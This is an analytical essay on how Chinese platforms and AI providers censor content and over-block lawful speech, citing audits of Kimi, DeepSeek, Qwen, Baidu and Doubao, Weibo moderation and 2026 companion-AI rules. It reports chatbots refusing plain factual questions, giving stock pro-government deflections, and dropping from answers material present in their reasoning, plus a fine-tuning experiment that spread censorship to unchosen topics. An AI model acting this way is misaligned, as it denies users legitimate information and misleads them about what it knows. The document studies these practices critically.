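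Weibo's filter missed posts it was meant to catch and held up harmless ones. While working as a censor at Weibo, Liu Lipeng wrote satirical posts about the Party under a pseudonym. His colleagues never deleted them because he avoided the flagged words and they ignored posts without a coloured flag. According to Batke and Edelson, as late as 2015, posts that replaced a banned word with one that sounded the same stayed up three times as long as similar posts that didn't. The filter also made people who used "freedom" in its ordinary sense wait for a moderator.

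Incentives also differ from post to post. A single complaint about a local official brings a platform almost no traffic, so the platform loses almost nothing by deleting it. A national scandal can bring millions of people to the site for days, and a platform that deletes everything about it may lose them to a competitor. In the decision rule, B is tiny for the complaint and large for the scandal. The same rule could therefore lead a company to over-censor small posts and resist orders about big stories.

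Political scientists who study this system as "delegated censorship" stress that control varies by layer and by stage. At each layer, from ministries to managers to individual moderators, people can make an order broader or narrower. Some of Weibo's moderators hunted enthusiastically for dissidents, but Liu Lipeng spent four months releasing thousands of posts at a time without reading them, and secretly restored accounts that others had frozen. After the Wenzhou crash, posts also stayed up because his team couldn't delete them as fast as people wrote them.

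A company can act before or after a post appears. The search company in the 2024 interview normally published first and reviewed later, but it reversed the order around sensitive anniversaries. It became more cautious at those times even though the written rules stayed the same. Platforms also report some users to the authorities. Research by Gallagher and Miller, quoted by Batke and Edelson, found that whom they reported depended less on what someone wrote than on how influential that person was and how widely others shared the post.

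This makes it hard to judge a platform as a whole. A researcher who studied only Weibo's keyword list would conclude that it censored far too much, but looking only at its response to directives might lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Deleted comments in Europe

Platforms also delete lawful speech in democracies. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States, published a study of comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in three European countries. Legal experts assessed deleted comments under each country's law and found that nearly all were legal:

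| Country | Legal share of deleted comments, Facebook | Legal share of deleted comments, YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Sweden | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| France | 92.1% | 87.5% |

Germany had the highest figures, as the theory of collateral censorship would predict. Its 2017 law, NetzDG, threatened large platforms with fines of up to 50 million euros for systematically failing to remove illegal content. But Sweden had no comparable law, and its figures were higher than France's and not far below Germany's. Something other than the threat of fines must explain most deletions of lawful content in Sweden.

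Platforms may have deleted some of the legal comments under their own rules, which ban spam and many legal insults. The researchers also couldn't see whether a comment was deleted by the platform, the owner of the page or the person who wrote it. And the percentages of deleted comments that were legal depend heavily on how much illegal speech there was to begin with. If only one comment in a thousand is illegal, nearly all deleted comments will be legal even on a platform that fears no regulator. A better measure of over-removal would be the share of all legal comments that a platform deleted because it feared a penalty, but nobody outside the company can observe that.

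The study is still a reason to interpret the Chinese figures cautiously, because some of the posts that disappeared from Chinese sites would have disappeared in Sweden too.

### From posts to answers

AI providers face several of the problems that made social media platforms over-cautious. Like platforms, they have to build their own keyword lists, interpret loosely worded rules and guess what officials will object to. They also have reason to watch their competitors, as Weibo does. Evidence from platforms suggests that providers are likely to differ in what they withhold, and that their filters will block some praise of the government along with the criticism.

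Weibo's resistance to censorship orders is less likely to carry over to chatbots. Weibo tolerated risky posts because big stories attracted users, who then attracted others. A chatbot's answer normally has only one reader, so it doesn't attract users in this way. Users who get too many refusals may switch to another chatbot, but only if political questions matter enough to them, and the other chatbot may also refuse.

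An AI provider also has fewer ways to compromise than Weibo's moderators had. They could leave a doubtful post up, see how many people forwarded it, and then stop it from spreading without deleting it, or they could make it visible only to its author. A provider's closest option is to deflect the question. It has to decide on an answer before or while the user reads it, with no early sign of whether anyone will share it.

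Over-censorship is also harder to measure in a chatbot than on a platform, where researchers can save posts, count those that disappear and judge whether they were lawful. Only the user sees a chatbot's refusal, and the model may never generate the answer it would otherwise have given. Outsiders can send their own questions to many models, much as the Hong Kong team did with blog hosts, but they can't tell how often ordinary users ask such questions or how many people have stopped asking.

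AI providers face one check that the platforms in these studies lacked. The 2025 standard tests whether a model answers harmless questions, whereas the system the CAC commissioned in 2020 tested only whether platforms caught banned posts.

Finally, a post has an author, who shares the blame for it and the work of censoring it. Most people know that the police can arrest them for what they post. The former ByteDance employee said that political speech made up a tiny fraction of what the company deleted, because Chinese users already knew what not to say. The threat of arrest doesn't deter a language model, so the provider has to supply all of the caution itself. An author can also complain when a post disappears, as the Beijing lawyer did when he phoned Sohu, but there is no author to complain when a chatbot withholds an answer.

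## How providers turn the duty into filters, and where the filters overreach

An AI provider has to turn loosely worded rules into software that can judge a message within seconds. A useful test of that software is the question "Who is the leader of China?", which a model should answer under the standard's refusal rule because it is plainly factual. But in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues found that some of China's best-known chatbots blocked it in March 2025. Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, blocked the question before writing anything if the user asked in Simplified Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen wrote an answer and then withdrew it, apparently because it contained Xi's name.

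A question like this passes through several layers of filtering, and each can catch lawful content.

### Before anyone asks

Filtering starts with the text a model learns from. A company gathers web pages, books and other documents, and removes those with too much prohibited material. This also removes lawful text, because the standard has companies accept or reject whole sources. If 6% of a sample from a news site is illegal or unhealthy, the company should drop the whole site, including the other 94%. The company must also check what it keeps by sampling at least 4,000 items by hand from each body of training data, and at least 96% must pass (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, *The party's AI*, 2025).

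Filtering the training data does not prevent every prohibited output. Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to remove everything objectionable from so much text, and a model can also make up a prohibited claim that was not in its training data. Filtering would not help with the question about China's leader either, since Xi's name is in every Chinese newspaper.

The company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on sample questions paired with the replies the company wants. The model learns to treat similar questions the same way, but the company can't fully control which questions the model treats as similar. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, demonstrated this with a small Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples plus a few that answered a question about Taiwan with a patriotic statement. With 30 of these added, the model gave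 censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese subjects, although none of the added examples concerned them. It still answered science questions, but skipped its usual reasoning more often.

This was a laboratory experiment, and companies may take more care to limit such side effects, but it shows how a model can come to avoid subjects that nobody at the company chose to restrict.

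### Checking the question

When a user sends a message, software checks it before the model responds. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked at this stage contained a term or combination of terms that triggered the block by itself. Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao all blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" They also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June, the date of the crackdown.

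A keyword check flags a word regardless of why it appears. The clearest examples come from finance. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models six routine questions, such as what the total revenue was, about each of 495 companies' annual reports. Each question came with relevant passages from the report, so the filters checked those too.

- Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company. Its report quotes a speech by Xi.
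- Kimi and GLM 5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused questions about the American fashion company Ralph Lauren. Its report mentions that protests in Hong Kong had disrupted business.
- Kimi refused six questions about Nintendo, whose report has no politically sensitive content at all.

None of the models from outside China refused anything. In the final results, the Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%, and Kimi had refused another 20 questions when Spörer used Moonshot's own service. A typical financial analyst would probably never notice the filter, but one who covers Kweichow Moutai would run into it repeatedly.

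Many chatbots search the web before they answer, which gives filters another point at which to block a response. In Ablove and colleagues' test, Kimi blocked 30 questions at least once after finding web pages but before starting its answer. At this stage, a harmless question can be blocked because of what other people have written about the subject.

### Checking the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical paper on its reasoning model R1, describes in unusual detail how the company checks answers. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a keyword list. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a list of eleven safety rules. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system then either retracts the answer or leaves it in place.

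Some of the eleven rules go well beyond Chinese law. One bars answers that "engage in harsh criticism or mockery", which Article 4 of the Interim Measures does not ban. Another covers predictions that could upset the public, such as a stock market crash within six months. A third requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations" without specifying them, so V3 has to infer which apply. No rule mentions political leaders, so DeepSeek's blocks on answers that name Xi must come from a very broad reading of these rules or from checks the paper doesn't describe.

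The company's own figures show how many acceptable answers this system costs. DeepSeek tested it on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics:

| R1's replies | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Rejected | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Safe (the remainder) | 69.2% | 64.2% |

The filter reduced unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points and safe ones by 5, so it blocked about one safe answer for every three unsafe ones. DeepSeek designed these questions to be risky. Ordinary questions would produce far fewer unsafe answers, so a larger share of the blocked answers would probably be harmless. The test also left out politics, where the rules are vaguest.

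If the check finds a problem after the model has started writing, the service has to remove text that is already on the screen. In Ablove and colleagues' tests, Qwen answered the question about China's leader correctly, then replaced the answer with a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen withdrew were on average nearly as long as those they left up. Baidu's chatbot sometimes left only a word or two visible.

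### Five services under the same rules

Ablove and colleagues presented their study at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. An automated browser typed every question into five services on five occasions between 9 and 16 March 2025, with web search switched on. The team recorded what appeared on the screen and what each company's servers sent, to tell at which stage a block occurred.

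| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Where most blocks occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Question (89%) |

Baidu blocked about 13 times as many questions as ByteDance, although both companies work under the same written rules. Much of Baidu's blocking was therefore probably its own choice, unless officials had privately given it much stricter orders. ByteDance has not obviously suffered for blocking less. Its chatbot, Doubao, was still operating in September 2026, when the CAC credited it with tightening its review of output.

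The table counts only visible blocks, though. A provider doesn't need an outside filter for a model that has learned to recite the official position. When the team asked why China had dismissed its foreign minister Qin Gang, Qwen's answer in one of five runs was that he had not been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. The other four answers mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. None of these answers counts as a block, and neither does a refusal written by the model itself. The team found only 11 such refusals, too few to explain Doubao's low total, but official-sounding answers might explain it.

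Differences between languages also suggest that companies use trained answers and filters as substitutes for each other. Alibaba's Qwen blocked two of three questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English, but usually answered both fully in Chinese. A company worried mainly about domestic readers would probably do the reverse. Alibaba may have let the model answer in Chinese because it had trained it more thoroughly on the official position in that language.

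Not every block in the study was over-censorship, since the experts deliberately chose sensitive questions and some answers may have contained prohibited claims. But it is hard to see what law required Baidu to repeatedly block answers to a question about the sources of tension between the United States and China.

### Reasoning that never reached the answer

Some suppression produces no error message. R1 writes out its reasoning before its final answer, so researchers can compare the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared them for 646 topics on which Chinese censors had removed articles. In February and March 2025, the researchers sent each topic to DeepSeek's official API with a request in Chinese to comment on it as a social issue.

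Only 12 topics were blocked outright, four with the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight with an empty reply. On another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the prompt but the final answer contained none of them. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Legal institutions, politics and history were most affected, while topics in technology and the environment showed no suppression.

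An answer can stay on the subject without repeating the user's words, so 72 may be too high. Qiu and colleagues also tested 20 harmless topics, such as global warming, and found no such omissions. This is weak evidence that harmless topics are unaffected, because even if their omission rate were also 11%, a sample of 20 would contain no omissions about one time in ten.

The team also tried to measure what was missing from answers that stayed on the subject. They had DeepSeek-V3 write an answer from R1's reasoning, then compared it word by word with R1's own answer. R1's answers more often lacked words such as "transparency" and "government", but also neutral ones such as "dimension" and "core". Some of these gaps may reflect V3's style, since it is a different model working from a different prompt. The 72 complete omissions are therefore better evidence of suppression than the word counts.

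### What remains in downloaded weights

Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download these and run the model on their own computer without the company's keyword lists and output checks. DeepSeek acknowledges this in its paper and advises developers to add similar checks. Comparing a downloaded model with the company's service can show which restrictions are part of the model and which come from the filters around it.

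Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* was an early comparison, made in 2024, of Chinese models' answers on an international platform and on their developers' own websites. Asked in Chinese about the rule of law, the version of the Baichuan model on the international platform said that politics and the interests of those in power could affect how China applied its laws. The version on the company's website said that Chinese courts were independent. DeepSeek's answers favoured the Party in both places. The test was small, and some models changed their answers when Yu repeated the question.

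Naseh and colleagues later showed how much censorship could be built into the weights. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model, discarded any that three non-Chinese models treated as harmful, and kept 10,030 English questions that R1 would not properly answer. For 97% of these, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China, and it refused the rest. When asked for the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. R1 therefore mostly deflects rather than refuses, so a count of refusals would miss most of its restrictions.

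The team had chosen these questions because R1 failed to answer them, so they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of those subjects. This is hard to reconcile with the audit by Qiu and colleagues, in which R1 reasoned about nearly every topic. The audit covered many milder topics and worded its requests differently, which may explain part of the difference.

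Other DeepSeek models answered most of the 10,030 questions. V3, running on Microsoft's cloud service, censored 13%. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored at most 0.3%. According to DeepSeek's paper, the company skipped the last stage of training for these small models because it only wanted to demonstrate the method. Some of the difference arises because the questions were chosen for R1's failure to answer them, so almost any other model would do better. But the fall from 100% to 0.3% is too large for selection alone to explain.

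The Interim Measures cover only public services in mainland China, so DeepSeek should face little legal risk when someone in Germany runs R1 on their own computer. A company that withheld content only because it was liable for each answer would therefore have reason to restrict its service in China and leave the weights alone. The six small models fit this prediction, but R1 does not.

R1 does not refute the liability explanation either, because DeepSeek offers the same model to the Chinese public, and maintaining one version is cheaper than maintaining two. The 2025 standard also tests direct output, which is another reason to restrict the model itself. But restrictions in the weights may have causes unrelated to fear of punishment, such as training text that censors had already shaped. The comparison therefore can't establish the motive for the restrictions it locates.

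Filters on hosted services also reach people outside China. In a smaller round of tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, Ablove and colleagues found the same pattern of blocking in all three places. Chinese law doesn't require a company to stop a user in Seoul from learning who leads China, but the company may find it easier to run one filter for everyone.

Even the same hosted model can respond differently depending on the route a prompt takes. When Spörer used an intermediary company to send the 20 questions that Kimi had refused, the model answered them all. But Qwen3 Max returned errors on sensitive prompts sent through an intermediary in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. The study attributes these errors to a filter on the server that stops prompts before they reach the model. Researchers who record such errors as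 refusals, as Liu and colleagues do, are measuring the whole service rather than the model alone.

### Why crude filters suit a cautious provider

A model's own refusals are unreliable. When the models in the NDSS study refused a question without help from a filter, they did so in only about three runs out of five. If a model refuses a dangerous question 60% of the time and otherwise answers it, the chance that at least one of ten people asking will get an answer is more than 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰), and one screenshot may be enough to cause trouble. The keyword checks at Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao blocked the same questions every time. Checks on answers were far less consistent because the wording of an answer changes from run to run. Of the 349 questions that lost an answer this way, only 29 lost it in all five runs.

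A provider that fears a rare but very large loss may accept losing many answers in exchange for this predictability, and it has little reason to make its filtering more precise.

Crude filters also save computing power. Comparing a message with a list takes almost none, and blocking the message at that point avoids generating an answer. Having a second model review every conversation would take much more, so DeepSeek sends V3 only those that match its list. V3 never reviews a conversation that the list misses, which gives the company a reason to make the list broad. A broad list does little harm if a match only leads to a second review, but where a match ends the conversation, every false match leaves the user without an answer.

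The simplest policy is to avoid a whole subject. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, discussing the Financial Times report of July 2024, notes that some companies had their models reject every question that touched on Xi. Such a rule needs no political judgement and is easy to train into a model. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, ten examples with an identical refusal led the model to censor 98.5% of new questions about Taiwan, compared with 82% when the examples had varied patriotic replies.

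### Buying filters from larger companies

Smaller companies can buy moderation instead of building it. Ryan and colleagues report that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have developed AI censorship platforms and sell them to smaller companies and organisations. They argue that the law created this market by requiring companies to censor their own services, and that competition has made compliance cheaper and faster. The customers include many kinds of online business, so it is unclear how many are chatbot providers.

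Buying a filter could reduce over-censorship if the seller understands the rules better than the buyer, since a start-up with no political specialists might otherwise block everything that looked risky. But the seller's mistakes spread to all its customers, and it has at least as much reason as they do to block too much. If officials punish a customer for a missed item, the customer will probably blame the seller, but few customers will ever learn which harmless questions the filter blocked.

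Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content censors and concluded that, despite automation, companies still need staff for cultural and political judgement. These staff can restore a social media post that a filter removed by mistake. If a filter wrongly blocks a chatbot's answer, they can adjust the filter's list for next time, but the user has already gone without an answer.

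The choice of supplier could also affect how much a provider withholds. Baidu and ByteDance both sell moderation products, and their own chatbots were at opposite ends of the NDSS results. If these products resemble the filters the companies use themselves, two start-ups with the same legal duty could withhold very different amounts because they bought from different sellers.

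## What providers' own policies and filings show

ByteDance runs two short-video services with similar features but separate users: Douyin in mainland China and TikTok abroad. Wang compared their published rules. Douyin's user agreement lists more than twenty types of banned or harmful content, most of which match or closely resemble items in the CAC's 2020 provisions. TikTok's guidelines are completely different and cover subjects such as youth safety and mental health, much like those of YouTube and Facebook.

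Douyin's agreement shows that the company knows the official lists and has given itself a contractual right to enforce them. A company that only repeats the law claims no power beyond it, so the agreement is not evidence of over-censorship. That evidence would have to come from what a company adds to the official lists or from what it does.

### DeepSeek's English terms

The English terms of use that DeepSeek (2026) last updated on 27 March look more like TikTok's guidelines than Douyin's agreement. Clause 3.4 lists ten types of content that users may not generate. Compared with Article 4 of the Interim Measures, the terms name almost none of the political items and add several personal ones:

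| Subject | Article 4 of the Interim Measures | DeepSeek's English terms |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion, separatism, harm to the nation's image | Banned | Not listed, though general clauses cover anything illegal |
| Core socialist values | Providers and users must uphold them | Not listed |
| Terrorism and extremism | Promotion banned | Promotion, incitement and glorification banned |
| Sexual content | Obscenity banned | Sexually explicit content banned, including sexual chatbots |
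| False information | "Fake and harmful information" banned | Users may not produce or spread false information |
| Insults | Not listed | Ban on content that is offensive or may upset another person |
| Impersonation | Not listed | Banned without a clear label or the person's consent |

The general clauses still cover the omitted political items. Clause 3.6 prohibits any use that violates "laws and regulations, regulatory policies" or that may do serious harm to society or the economy. It doesn't specify which country's laws count, and "regulatory policies" could include official guidance that never became law. It also prohibits uses that may harm DeepSeek's own "rights and interests". If an official might object to an answer about presidential term limits, DeepSeek could argue that the question harms its interests, even though no law prohibits asking it.

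Some of the added items are just as broad. A rule against content that may embarrass or upset someone would cover almost any critical biography. DeepSeek could not enforce that rule literally without making its chatbot useless for history and news, so the wording is poor evidence of what the company blocks.

Clause 3.3 comes closest to disclosing censorship. It allows DeepSeek to review users' behaviour, set up "risk filtering mechanisms" and build databases of illegal content features, all to meet legal requirements. A user whose answer about Xi vanished from the screen could learn from the clause that DeepSeek runs filters, but not which subjects they cover. The clause also doesn't mention that a model may have learned to repeat official positions without any filter. R1 gave its stock replies about Taiwan to questions in English, so the English list doesn't mean that political restrictions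 apply only in Chinese.

DeepSeek acknowledges that regulation affects its product. In an older agreement, it told users that functions would change with "changes in relevant regulatory policies", and its current terms mention changes in laws and regulations. Under clause 1.5, features may also vary between jurisdictions, so the contract allows DeepSeek to filter less in Seoul than in Shanghai.

Companies that build products on DeepSeek's model accept these restrictions too, because the *DeepSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) supplements the general terms for developers who use the programming interface. A start-up that offers such a product to the Chinese public can therefore face both its own legal duties and its supplier's more loosely worded catch-all clauses.

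### Who pays for a bad answer, and for a missing one

Article 9 of the Interim Measures treats the provider as the producer of its model's output. But clause 4.1 of DeepSeek's contract with users makes them responsible for what they type and for the corresponding output, and under clause 5.1 no output represents DeepSeek's views. These clauses may help the company in a dispute with a user, but regulators are not party to the contract and can still punish DeepSeek.

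Clause 8.2 of DeepSeek's terms also requires users who break them to compensate the company for costs that include legal fees and "administrative fines incurred in protecting our rights". If DeepSeek was also at fault, the two sides share the liability accordingly.

A provider that could pass its fines on to users would have a smaller loss L in the decision rule, and so less reason to refuse. The clause probably changes little in practice, because few users could pay a fine of 10 million yuan and none could compensate DeepSeek for the closure of its service. Someone who asks an ordinary factual question has probably not broken the terms, so if an official disliked the answer, DeepSeek would have no user to recover the fine from.

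By contrast, wrongly withholding an answer costs DeepSeek almost nothing under the contract. DeepSeek doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service or reliable answers, and as far as the law allows, it caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Users can send complaints and suggestions, but DeepSeek does not promise in its complaints clause to review a blocked answer. Users can object, however, if DeepSeek restricts them because it suspects their account information is false.

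American developers also limit their liability to users, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec endorses people's freedom to explore controversial subjects without arbitrary restrictions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that unhelpfulness has real downsides and that an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe. Models can fall short of these stated intentions, but users can still judge an unnecessary refusal against a published standard. The closest equivalent in China is the national standard's duty to answer, which comes from the state rather than the provider.

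### The 2026 measures on human-like AI

User agreements show little about how providers respond to new rules. In the summer of 2026, several large providers withdrew a popular feature just before new measures took effect, so their actions can be compared with what the measures required.

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on AI services that simulate a human personality. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that provide ongoing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction.

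The final measures are narrower in scope than the draft that the CAC published on 27 December 2025. The draft covered emotional interaction of any length, and its article on scope did not list the exempt services. The draft also barred providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users, according to a Mayer Brown summary on Mondaq. The final measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, so providers may still offer virtual partners to adults.

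A provider that does so takes on many duties. It must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use
- avoid "excessively catering to users" or making them emotionally dependent
- step in when a user seems likely to attempt suicide, and contact a guardian or emergency contact
- identify minors and move them to a restricted mode

Article 8 also repeats most of the familiar political prohibitions and adds "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of its history that it rejects. An AI companion that discusses the Cultural Revolution could therefore get its provider into trouble even if it doesn't make users emotionally dependent.

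Providers must assess the safety of such a service before launching it, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They send each assessment report to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews reports once a year. App stores have to check that an app has completed its assessment and can remove one that breaks the rules.

Large providers had much more to fear from losing a service than from the fines, which are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, authorities can order a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, to stop the service and can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan, a fiftieth of the maximum under the Cybersecurity Law.

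### What the companies withdrew

The feature let users create AI characters, usually called agents (智能体), by writing a short description, and publish them for others to talk to. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* lists virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols among the most popular kinds. Others helped with study or writing.

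| Service | Company | What happened to user-made agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Tencent | Some popular characters removed in mid-June, the whole feature on 30 June |
| Doubao | ByteDance | Feature closed on 15 July, with users directed to a separate app, Maoxiang |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Feature closed on 15 July, ending access to past conversations that users had not saved |
| Miaoshi | NetEase Cloud Music | Closure of the service announced |

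The main chatbots kept working. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, though only some used these agents. Some users had modelled a character on a dead relative or had talked to one daily for two years. One user, Li, told Fortune (2026) that it was as if their parents had forced the two of them apart. Some parents of young children were relieved.

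The companies' public explanations were brief. Southern Metropolis Daily's *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (2026) reports that Doubao's notice attributed the closure to a "product function adjustment" (产品功能调整), an explanation that did not mention the measures. But *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) likewise reports that Alibaba withdrew its agents until it could work out how to comply.

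The timing strongly suggests that the rules played a part. Three competitors closed the same feature within about two weeks, two of them on the day the measures took effect.

### Did this go further than the text?

The companies removed study helpers and writing assistants along with the virtual lovers, although the measures exempt such tools when they involve no ongoing emotional interaction. Southern Metropolis Daily asked whether the tools would return, but Alibaba and Tencent had not replied by publication.

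In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), published by the state-run Science and Technology Daily, experts also distinguished tools from companions. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that agents for tasks such as office work and research fell outside the measures. Huang Wenhong of a government-affiliated research institute said the measures set safety limits rather than holding back development.

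The loss of these tools is a weak example of over-censorship, because users could still ask the main chatbot for help with homework. Removing companions for adults had a greater effect, since an ordinary chatbot does not replace a character with whom a user has a long history. The measures didn't ban those companions either. They did require safeguards, though, so temporarily closing the feature may have been the only lawful choice for a provider that hadn't built them by 15 July.

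The boundary between the two kinds of agent is also unclear. Just Security calls the concept of sustained emotional interaction "murky" and points out that a study bot can become a friend. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) recommends defining the core concepts with a general description and a list of examples. The measures call for services to be regulated by type and level of risk, but officials had still not published the detailed standards in early July, days before the measures took effect.

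The big providers removed the whole category of agents, much as a cautious company might refuse every question about Xi because it can't tell which answers are safe. They could have responded less drastically, for example by adopting users' suggestions of real-name checks or a paid service for adults, or by keeping agents that plainly had no personality.

### Fear, cost or a failing product

User-made agents are unusually hard to moderate because a moderator can review a character's description before publication, but not everything it will later write. The blog post *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* (2026) contrasts this with video platforms, which can review each upload once. If a user can take a conversation in three directions at every turn, ten turns with a single character allow 59,049 different conversations (3¹⁰). According to the post, Doubao had 8 million characters.

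*豆包、千问等头部AI平台关停C端智能体功能，B端智能体或迎来新发展* (文, 2026) reports the same explanation from industry analysts, that general chatbots could not control the risk from so many user-made characters and that rebuilding the controls would have cost too much. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI擬人化互動新規15日上路 豆包、千問AI代理同日下線*, a content-safety specialist told reporters that several platforms had withdrawn features before finishing their risk assessments.

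The feature also used a lot of computing power for casual conversations with characters and brought in little revenue, and Alibaba was moving resources towards business customers. According to the blog post, the measures gave the companies a plausible reason to drop a product that had never succeeded commercially.

Regulators had also started punishing abuses before the measures took effect. On 26 June Shanghai's cyberspace office announced that it had removed more than 14,000 agents. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI代理違規 官方大整頓* (2026) reports that the targets included gambling agents and "one-click undressing" tools on a service run by MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company. Neither kind depends on emotional interaction, so a company worried about this campaign had reason to check more than its companion agents.

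Low revenue and fear of punishment could both have contributed to the withdrawals. Providers gained little from these agents, so the decision rule predicts that they would withdraw them. But because the gain was small, the withdrawals don't show how much of the decision was due to liability. If a provider withdrew a profitable feature under the same rules, that would be much stronger evidence.

ByteDance closed the feature in Doubao but kept Maoxiang, an app built around talking to characters. According to Yicai's Chinese report on the withdrawals, developers could also still make human-like agents with Coze, another ByteDance product. ByteDance evidently didn't think the measures prohibited such characters altogether. It may have wanted to keep them away from its most valuable app, since an app store that found a violation could remove all of Doubao, including the parts unrelated to companionship.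 ByteDance couldn't protect Maoxiang by removing the characters, because they are the product.

Baidu had already moved its companion product into a separate app, Yuexia, so its main chatbot had no comparable feature to withdraw. Smaller companion apps also kept running. The strictest response therefore came from companies with large general-purpose services to protect, even though the same rules applied to all of them.

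### What published policies leave out

A company's internal instructions can differ sharply from its public rules. In 2019 the Guardian reported on leaked TikTok documents with instructions for moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square or Tibetan independence. TikTok replied that the documents were out of date or had never been in use. Nobody could have determined which account is right from guidelines about youth safety.

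DeepSeek's terms indicate that a database of illegal content features may exist, but they, too, omit details, including what the database contains and how close a match has to be before the software blocks an answer. Two companies with identical terms could set very different blocking thresholds, as Baidu and ByteDance may have done under the same laws.

The assessments that providers send to regulators should contain more than their user agreements do. For human-like services, they must cover training data, complaint handling and how the provider responds to users in crisis. For ordinary chatbots, the national standard calls for a test of how often the model refuses harmless questions. User agreements don't include these refusal rates, so outsiders usually have to test the services themselves.

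Maoxiang's product differed from its privacy policy. Its age checks were lax. In July 2026 the policy stated only that the app "may" require age verification, and a child could avoid the restricted mode by using an adult's identity. But when Beijing Daily tried that mode, only four characters remained: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese. This was stricter than the text of the measures, which forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors but allow other characters, with a parent's consent for children under 14.

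## How far models refuse beyond the rules, and whether liability explains it

Three studies published in 2026 sent requests to Chinese models, and each found that the models withheld information or help that the written rules do not clearly forbid. The cause is harder to establish, because a chatbot could give the same refusal whether its company feared a fine, followed a private order or trained it on censored text.

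### Factual questions about China

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. Every question was a plain request to be told about something, such as the Great Firewall, the Dalai Lama or the Cultural Revolution. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused much more often than the American ones:

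| Model | Year | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | Four from 2023, one from 2025 | 0% to 3% |

Seven of the nine models date from 2023, including three of the four Chinese ones. The figures therefore mostly describe the first Chinese chatbots, and today's may behave differently.

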